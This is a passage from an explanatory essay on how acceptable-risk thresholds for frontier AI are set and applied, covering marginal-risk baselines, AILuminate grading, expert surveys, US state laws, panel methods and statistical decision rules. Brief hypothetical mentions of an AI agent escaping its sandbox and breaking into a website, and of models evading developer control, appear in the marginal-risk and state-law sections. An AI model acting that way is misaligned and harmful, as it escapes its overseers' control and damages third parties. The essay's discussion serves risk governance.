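
For misuse, the natural baseline is what criminals could do without AI. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* start from this baseline, and the marginal risk is whatever AI adds to it.

The idea became prominent in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that anyone claiming such a model is dangerous should first name the threat, then establish how much of it exists without open models and what defences already work against it. They should then show what the model adds and how hard that addition would be to defend against, stating their assumptions. This approach is useful because a test of dangerous knowledge will count against a model that explains a laboratory step found in any textbook, although the explanation gives a criminal almost nothing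 new. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

A marginal risk that is low at release can rise later. Users can weaken an open model's protections by fine-tuning it (training it further). The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new measurement of the marginal risk.

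The baseline is also getting harder to measure. Recent crime statistics already include attacks by people who used AI, so researchers have to estimate what would happen without it from older cases and expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. In the fraud example, that choice determines whether the result is a rise of 3 points or a fall of 0.5.

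*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* observes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline risk to subtract, because a world without AI contains no AI that could escape control. The marginal risk of AI as a whole is therefore the total risk, and comparing one model with another can't reduce it.

### Ten small steps

A developer's own previous model is the most convenient baseline. The developer can run both models through the same tests, and a sudden jump in failures shows that something has gone wrong. The trouble comes from repeating the comparison. Suppose a developer allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the one before. After ten releases the risk is

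1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start, and every release has passed. After twenty it is 6.7 times. Anthropic released a new version of Mythos every two or three months in the second half of 2026, and at that pace ten releases take about two years.

Alaga and Chen, as summarised by Ziosi and colleagues, liken using existing models as the baseline to boiling a frog, because absolute risk can rise unnoticed across the whole field when each comparison starts from a level that has already moved. Raman and colleagues warn that this practice could lead to exponential growth in risk. They especially oppose judging each open-weight release against the previous one, which they call a "slippery slope".

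This drift can happen even without a 10% allowance, because tests can miss small increases. If a model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios, a rise of a tenth takes it to 3.3%, and testers would need to run each model on more than 50,000 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 1,800 scenarios, a developer could honestly report "no significant difference" after each of ten such rises, while the risk more than doubled. GAMAB forbids any increase, so on paper it rules out this drift, but it only works if the regulator can detect the increase.

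The obvious repair is to keep one old model as a permanent reference and test every new model against both that reference and the model before it. With a 10% limit, the second release in the example would already fail, at 21% above the original. The old model then becomes something like a fixed threshold, so somebody has to explain why its level of risk was acceptable. This is still an improvement, because critics can argue about a level that doesn't change.

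### When a rival sets the standard

Comparison with competitors allows the same drift, though no single company is responsible for it. Two developers can take turns releasing models slightly riskier than the other's latest. Ziosi and colleagues warn that benchmarking against peers, a practice for which they cite Williams and colleagues (2025), may speed up the drift and create a false sense of safety.

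Defenders of judging a model by its marginal risk argue that a developer can control only the risk it adds. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, which together make possible 100 extra cyberattacks a year. If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would switch to the other four, and there would still be 100 extra attacks. The company would lose its customers without protecting anyone, so it can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero.

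All five companies can say so, however, and their marginal risks then add up to zero even though the models together cause 100 attacks. Both figures are correct. Marginal risk is the right number for one company deciding alone whether to hold back, but not for a regulator who could restrain all five, or for the companies themselves if they could agree. Koessler and colleagues add that counting the risk from rivals' *expected* models could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

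The defence also works only for harms in which one model can replace another. Criminals who want help with an attack can go to whichever company's model refuses least. But if a company's agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into a website, that damage adds to whatever a rival's agent does elsewhere, so the developer can't excuse weak protection against its own model's misbehaviour by pointing to a competitor.

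Several companies' safety frameworks take competitors into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had a looser provision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reads version 3.0 of the company's framework as allowing marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a release, and gives it a lower score for risk tolerance as a result. Anthropic also gives weight to marginal risk.

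OpenAI's conditions are sensible, and the public acknowledgement would at least let others object. But a company can easily stay "more protective" than a careless rival. If the rival blocks half of all dangerous requests, a company that cut its own rate from 99% to 60% would still be more protective, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent such a cut, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since every company in the 2025 evaluation scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that others can verify. A narrower clause would let a company relax only the safeguards that the rival's model had made pointless, and only after publishing its estimate of the effect.

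### Grading against a panel of reference models

A panel chosen by an outside body removes some of these temptations, because no developer picks its own baseline. The industry consortium MLCommons uses such a panel in AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots respond unacceptably to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A group of AI models together judges whether each response violates the rules, and a system's score is the percentage of its responses that do.

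To turn scores into grades, MLCommons first looks at "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the two that score best and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. It then divides the tested system's score by the reference score. Only the top grade has a fixed limit:

| Grade | What it requires | If the reference is 4% | If the reference is 1% |
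| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | up to 2% | up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 2% to 6% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 6% to 12% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | 12% or more | 3% or more |

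The same chatbot, with 3% violations, would be rated Good against a reference of 4% and Poor against a reference of 1%. Ghosh and colleagues intend this and expect the standard to rise as small open models improve. As long as the prompts and the pool of older systems stay the same, a new model can lower the reference rate but never raise it. The ten small steps that can loosen a comparison with the latest system therefore can't happen here.

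If small models became so safe that the reference rate fell below 0.2%, the scale would stop working as designed. Half the reference rate would then be less than 0.1%, so every system that qualified as Very Good would already be Excellent.

The relative scale is also meant to reduce the effect of errors by the AI jury, which tends to mark acceptable answers as violations. The jury makes the same mistake with the reference systems, so much of the error cancels, but not all of it. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 1% and the reference's is 2%, which earns a grade of Very Good. If the jury wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, the measured rates become about 3% and 4%, and the grade falls to Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades.

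Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for non-technical people facing yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" A grade of Good isn't enough to decide, because it means only that the chatbot behaves about as well as the better small open models, which may not be safe enough for, say, a service used by teenagers. Even a grade of Excellent allows one violation per 1,000 test prompts, which would be 1,000 violations a day on a service that receives a million such prompts daily. The test also leaves out expert attackers who adapt to a particular model, whom Ghosh and colleagues expect to succeed much more often.

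The MLCommons standard changes over time, so a company that publishes a grade must give the benchmark's version number. Once MLCommons retires that version, the company must label the result obsolete and unfit for decisions about safety.

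## Who should set the reference point

MLCommons grades chatbots against a reference that no single developer picks, but the consortium still had to decide which systems belong in the pool and where each grade begins. Other reference points depend on similar choices, such as the 0.1% in the American nuclear goals or the $50 million in the fraud example. Several kinds of people and organisations could make these choices for AI:

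| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Best on their own models | Severe, because they sell the product | Weak | Days or weeks |
| Industry bodies | Good, pooled from members | Severe, because members pay for them | Weak | Months |
| Standards bodies | Good but often dated | Moderate, since companies can afford to send the most staff | Moderate | Years |
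| Regulators | Moderate, and dependent on developers for access | Moderate, from lobbying and fear of blame | Strong if a law gives them the task | Months or years |
| Legislatures | Weak on technical matters | Moderate, from lobbying and donations | Strongest | Usually years |
| Expert panels | Good | Varies, since many experts work for developers or take their money | Depends on who appoints them | Months |
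| The public | Weak on technology, best on its own values | Small for most people | Strong | Days for a poll, months for a deliberation |

These ratings are rough. Still, the people who know most about the models mostly have the weakest claim to decide for everyone else.

A conflict of interest can distort a developer's threshold even if the developer is honest. In Jeffrey's skating formula, an action is worthwhile when the probability that it goes well exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain and *L* the loss. Suppose a release that goes well brings its developer a gain of 10, in any unit, and brings everyone else another 10. If it ends in disaster, the developer loses 90 and other people lose 1,000. Counting only its own gains and losses, the developer needs to be

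90 / (10 + 90) = 90%

sure that the release is safe. Society as a whole needs to be

1,090 / (20 + 1,090) ≈ 98%

sure. A developer that is 95% sure would release the model in good conscience, and everyone else would have reason to stop it. Better data about the model would not remove this gap, because it comes from losses that the developer doesn't bear.

Industry bodies have the same problem. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) says that cross-industry initiatives can't necessarily count as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. Newman and her co-authors, who also worked on the Berkeley center's eight intolerable-risk thresholds, want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them, citing food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety. Standards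 bodies are less closely tied to the product, but a general standard such as ISO 31000 lets each organisation set its own criteria.

Companies have the advantage of speed. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra faster than any legislature was likely to act. Some lawmakers accept this advantage. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not intend the framework to replace legislation, but it would let the labs decide how much risk to accept, so the sponsors were giving up some legitimacy to gain time.

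### A survey of 166 experts

The first survey about thresholds for advanced AI found wide support for sharing the decision. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 268 members of an OECD expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it in autumn 2024. Of these 379 people, 166 (44%) took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and the number of answers per question fell from about 160 at the start to about 115 at the end.

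| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Leaving the decision to companies alone scored lowest of all the statements in the survey. The highest-scoring statement, with an average of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set came second, at 1.54.

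Participants also wanted the panel to hear from many groups. Academic and research institutions scored highest, at 1.43, AI companies scored 1.12, and the public scored lowest, at 0.66. Some participants explained that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask voters to choose a benchmark score, but a poor reason to leave them out of deciding how much harm a benefit is worth, since technical knowledge doesn't help with that decision.

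The experts agreed much less about how to set a threshold. Basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, on other industries' limits or on cost-benefit analysis each got weak support, with ratings of about 0.6. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour got −0.02. The experts agreed that a company should look harder at a system whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold (1.49), but the average rating for a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing it, was 0.00. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training.

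Participants from the private sector were less supportive of outside control. Their average rating was 0.50 for the proposal that developers should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They were also neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, averaging −0.08, while the others averaged 0.70. Only about 25 participants came from the private sector, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

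The 1.08 rating may also overstate support for a broad panel. The statement did not specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed, and it is easy to agree with a panel that includes everyone. People who advise the OECD may also favor such panels more than most people do. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied they were.

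Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a public consultation on its website from July to October 2024, with six open questions. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. Anyone could take part, but the OECD advertised the consultation through its blog, email and LinkedIn, so the answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

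### How much risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay for the same reduction.

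These questions improve on the 1978 study by Fischhoff, in which participants could ask for more safety without giving anything up. But the answers don't yield a threshold, because a regulator could use them to defend any number from one in 30 million to one in 100. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% bargain would take it, then at least 44% of the sample (94% + 50% − 100%) wanted aviation's level of safety and would also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough reward. Those two answers may be consistent, since the aviation question offered no reward.

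Noetel, who argues for regulation, gets the figure of 4,000 by comparing expert forecasters' estimates of AI risk with the risk of flying. The figure appears to be a ratio of average deaths per year. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full airliners a day, the image Noetel uses. An average like this does not distinguish a small chance of an enormous disaster from a steady number of deaths every day.

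American polls show more clearly whom people want to decide. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Neither poll shows what the standard should be.

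### State laws define a catastrophe but not an acceptable risk

American states have made part of the decision. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law sets a figure for severity but not for probability, where it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

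California's SB 53 lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must follow this framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. California can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its own rules, but the law sets no limit that the state could use to judge those rules too lenient. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch".

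The legislature did set one baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend its chatbot's answer by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents some of the drift in the baseline that comes from comparing models with their competitors.

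New York went further in the first version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. It banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is vague, but it would have let somebody other than the developer decide that a risk was too high. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers removed this ban in March 2026, along with a requirement to hire an independent auditor every year, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, the thresholds are again those "used by the large frontier developer", which must describe them in detail.

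New York could still set stricter terms. Its Department of Financial Services will enforce the law from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules as broad, but it is unclear whether the department could use this power to limit risk. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, one of the law's sponsors, introduced a New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would require minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

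Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, keeps the audit requirement that New York dropped and mandates yearly independent audits starting in 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Tech industry groups had objected that certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. The NYU center replies that the industry has until 2028 to prepare and that the audit is fairly modest. This reply is persuasive mainly because the auditor does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is still disputed.

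All three laws share a weakness in that developers have a reason to promise less if the penalties apply only to broken promises. A promise to "consider" stopping is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a precise threshold. The NYU center notes that several labs already make commitments too vague to audit.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that it asks of companies:

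1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate "as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

None of these layers includes an acceptable level of risk. A control can work as intended and still leave too much danger. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter does so. The auditor can report that it works, but if the model receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month, 500 get through. The accord leaves the company to decide whether 500 is too many.

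The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may eventually agree on a threshold, but as an industry group they would have conflicts of interest in setting it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### Three federal proposals

Three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would shift the decision to the government. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

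| Proposal | Who would set the criterion | How the government could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would probably judge case by case | By blocking a model it considers dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | In practice, whoever decides on approvals | By refusing approval, which an advanced model would need before release |
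| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | In practice, the regulator, informed by government evaluators working inside AI companies | By blocking a dangerous model, or by limiting how fast capabilities grow |

The main practical difference is that when officials can't decide, a model is released if they only have the power to block it, but not if the developer needs their approval. This default could matter more than the wording of the criterion for a result like Anthropic's estimate of AI-accelerated research, whose interval included the threshold.

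The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the example with the 90% and 98% thresholds, liability would add some of other people's losses to the developer's own, so its threshold would move towards society's without anyone specifying a number. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability works less well for the largest disasters. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at its recent pace Anthropic would release six or more new versions of Mythos in that time.

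### Self-grading and unchecked officials

Critics object that companies now assess their own models. A developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and earns money if the model passes. In the Oxford survey, the worry that companies might play down risks to stay within a threshold averaged 1.44. Outside auditors don't fix this if they can only check a company's results against the threshold it chose.

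Developers can fairly reply that they understand their models best, and that a regulator without that knowledge could ban harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Some have also acted against their short-term interest, as OpenAI did with Astra, but companies may not do so when a competitor is about to release something better.

People who distrust government raise the opposite objection. An official who can block any model as dangerous without stating a threshold can treat two similar companies differently, and neither can prove it. Developers can't plan, because they don't know which result would stop a release. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but won't notice a medical discovery they delayed. Lobbying, or political pressure to beat foreign rivals, could instead make them too lenient.

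Regulators do work under vague standards, as the American nuclear regulator did before it adopted its safety goals. But that regulator could rely on detailed engineering rules, which AI regulators don't have yet. Written reasons, a right of appeal and consistency with past decisions would make arbitrary treatment less likely. These safeguards work better with a stated threshold, because a court can then check whether the official applied it.

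Both objections are strong, and they point to the same remedy. Someone who doesn't gain from the verdict should set the criterion before the result arrives. A legislature, or a regulator with a clear mandate, has the best claim to decide how much harm is tolerable. It doesn't need to know how language models work to do this, just as the nuclear regulator didn't need to design a reactor to choose 0.1%. Experts can then work out which test results correspond to that amount of harm, using data that developers have to supply.

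The experts' part could hide the value judgement again. At a session that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD organised around the Paris summit, participants warned that expressing a threshold in numbers can conceal how much it depends on values. A panel therefore needs a procedure that leaves its disagreements visible.

### How a panel could set a mark

School examiners can set a pass mark using the Angoff method, named after the American testing expert William Angoff. The judges first agree on a description of a borderline candidate. Working alone, each judge then estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly and adds up the chances. The pass mark is the average of the judges' totals. Many panels then discuss the estimates, look at real candidates' results and make new estimates.

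To adapt the method to AI, the panel would picture a model that is only just safe enough to release with a stated set of safeguards. For a dangerous skill, the mark is a ceiling instead of a minimum. Here are invented estimates from four judges for a test of five tasks in the fraud example:

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a believable script | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
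| Find out who approves transfers | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Imitate an executive's voice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Answer an unexpected question | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Win back a suspicious employee | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **3.00** | **2.90** | **3.00** | **3.10** | **3.00** |

The panel's ceiling is 3 tasks out of 5, or 60%. The judges' own ceilings range from 58% to 62%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of under 2 percentage points, so this panel can report an agreement. Every judge would release a model that scores 50%.

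Suppose another panel's totals are 1.6, 1.8, 4.2 and 4.4. The average is again 3.00, so the ceiling is again 60%. But two judges would set the ceiling at 32% and 36%, and the other two at 84% and 88%. The standard deviation is about 30 points, and no judge is within 20 points of the average. A model that scores 50% would pass, although half the panel considers it too dangerous. An honest report would present the disagreement, including both positions and the reasons for them.

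Adding judges would not help. If 100 judges split the same way, the standard error (a measure of how precisely the panel has estimated its average) would fall below 3 points. The 60% ceiling would then look precise even though nobody on the panel supported it. The panel should publish the spread among its judges.

Estimates for single tasks help show what the judges disagree about. If one judge gives lower estimates on every task, that judge probably has a stricter idea of an acceptable model, which is a difference in values. If the judges differ on only one task, such as imitating a voice, they may disagree about how hard or how dangerous it is, and an experiment could settle the matter. Discussion between rounds can narrow either kind of disagreement, but judges sometimes change their estimates because a senior colleague has spoken, so the panel should publish the estimates from the first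 round as well as the last.

The method is harder to use for AI than for schools because teachers have taught many pupils who barely passed, but no model is known to be barely safe. The panel can partly make up for this by checking which models already on the market its ceiling would have stopped. If it would have stopped all of them, the judges should either explain why those releases were mistakes or reconsider the ceiling. Medical boards learned to make a similar check by working out how many students a proposed pass mark would fail.

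The spread also measures how much power whoever picks the judges has. In the divided panel, replacing the strictest judge with one who agrees with the most lenient raises the ceiling from 60% to 74%. In the panel that agrees, replacing any judge with a copy of another moves the ceiling by at most 1 percentage point. A company or minister who appoints a divided panel can therefore come close to choosing the result.

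## Judging an uncertain result against a threshold

Once a legislature or a panel has chosen a threshold, an evaluator must apply it to a result that is only an estimate. Suppose a model produces 3 harmful outputs in 300 trials. The measured rate is 1%, but chance affects the count, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Whether the model passes depends on both the threshold and the *decision rule*, which determines how to reach a verdict by comparing the uncertain result with the threshold.

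### One result under three rules

An evaluator could reasonably use any of these rules:

- *Estimate rule:* the model passes if the measured rate is below the threshold.
- *Strict rule:* the model passes only if the whole interval is below the threshold.
- *Lenient rule:* the model fails only if the whole interval is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Estimate rule | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
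| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1% | Fail, but only just | Fail | Pass |
| 2% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

People who disagree about the rule can still agree on whether the model passes if the threshold is 0.1% or 3%, but not if it is 1% or 2%. At 1%, the wording of the estimate rule also matters, because the measured rate equals the threshold. The model fails if its rate has to be "below 1%" and passes if it has to be "at most 1%".

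One harmful output more or fewer would end the agreement at one of the two ends. With a fourth harmful output, the interval would reach about 3.4%, and the model would fail the strict rule at 3%. With only two, the interval would start at about 0.08%, and the model would pass the lenient rule at 0.1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a similar real result. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response from its model Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, so the rules would give different verdicts at a 3% threshold. The testers counted prompts instead of responses, although they had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

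The estimate rule is the simplest, and it is easy to use without noticing. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The example gives no interval. If the score were a failure rate from 100 trials, the interval would run from about 11% to 27%, and the system would fail the strict rule. UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, explains in an appendix to its guidance *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) why simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own.

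### Moving the pass line

The standard treatment is JCGM 106, a measurement guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprints in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide calls the estimate rule "simple acceptance", or "shared risk" because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. If a measured value lies very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%.

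Users of this rule therefore usually limit how uncertain the measurement may be. In one of the guide's examples, the uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest permitted error. A similar requirement for a 2% threshold would allow an uncertainty of about 0.67 percentage points either way. A test with 300 trials and a 1% rate has an uncertainty of about 1.15 points, so the evaluator would need roughly 900 trials to meet the requirement.

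The other solution is a *guard band*, a gap between the limit and the measured value at which the verdict changes. Police use one when they issue speeding tickets. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If officers issue tickets only from 107 km/h, they can be at least 99.9% sure that a ticketed driver was speeding. This protects drivers from false accusations but lets some speeders go.

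A guard band inside the limit protects the customer. A common default sets the pass line inside the limit by twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is actually outside the limit to 2.3% at most. The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice also makes it harder to pass.

The strict and lenient rules amount to guard bands on opposite sides of the threshold. With 300 trials and a 2% threshold, they produce very different errors:

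| Rule | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of failing a model whose true rate is 1% | Chance of passing a model whose true rate is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 0 or 1 | 80% | under 0.01% |
| Estimate | up to 5 | 8% | 2% |
| Lenient | up to 11 | under 0.01% | 46% |

The strict rule counts uncertainty against release and requires the developer to prove that the model is safe enough, while the lenient rule requires whoever wants to stop the model to prove that it is too dangerous. The lenient rule rewards a developer for testing less. A model with a true rate of 4% would pass the lenient rule about 94% of the time if it were tested in only 10 trials. The strict rule gives the developer a reason to run more trials, since a good model can pass only if the interval is narrow.

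The guide treats the choice of limits and pass lines as "business or policy decisions". Kaur shows how to base that choice on how bad each of the two errors would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the evaluator should be about 99% sure that a model is safe before passing it. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is either an acceptable 1% or an unacceptable 4%, and both seemed equally likely before the test. Three harmful outputs in 300 are about 145 times as likely at 1% as at 4%, so the evaluator can be 99.3% sure that the model is acceptable. But if the unacceptable rate is 2%, the same result is only about 2.5 times as likely at 1%, and the evaluator can be only 72% sure.

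An evaluator can also use both guard bands and return a third verdict, "undecided", when the interval includes the threshold. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" is a similar idea. "Undecided" is the most accurate verdict for 3 in 300 at a threshold of 2%, but someone still has to decide whether an undecided model may be released while testing continues. New trials should add to the old ones instead of replacing them. If a developer could repeat the 300-trial test ten times and report only the best result, a model with a true rate of 4% would pass the estimate rule about 17% of the time instead of 2%.

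### How much a clean record proves

For a threshold as low as 0.1%, even a perfect score may not be enough. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

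*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, no failures in *n* trials supports a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

| Threshold | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- |
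| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

No model could demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1% in 300 trials, even if it never failed, so every model would fail a 300-trial test that used that threshold and the strict rule. At one trial per second, 3 billion trials would take 95 years. A thousand copies of a model could run them in about five weeks, but nobody could write 3 billion realistic and genuinely different test situations.

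Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven were large enough to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The largest, with 2,100 items, could support a bound of 0.14% at best, far above what a catastrophic harm would require. There is a 59% chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate would get through a popular suite of 520 prompts without failing once. Kaur still sees some value in benchmarks. For a common harm, a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, because a bad model should have produced failures.

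The upper bound can also mislead a decision-maker who treats it as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds meant to be conservative may backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. Suppose a new filter has had no failures in 30 trials, which gives an upper bound of 10%, and the old one has had 50 in 1,000, a measured rate of 5%. Someone who compares these figures would keep the old filter, although the new one may well be better.

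The zero-failure results that developers publish often don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several of them. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as *n*, because attempts at one task are not independent samples of everything the model might do. A "0%" reported without a count may not mean zero failures, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

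A bound on one attempt also doesn't limit what an agent can do if it keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. The test doesn't show whether the agent would keep its progress in real use.

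### Errors that more trials do not remove

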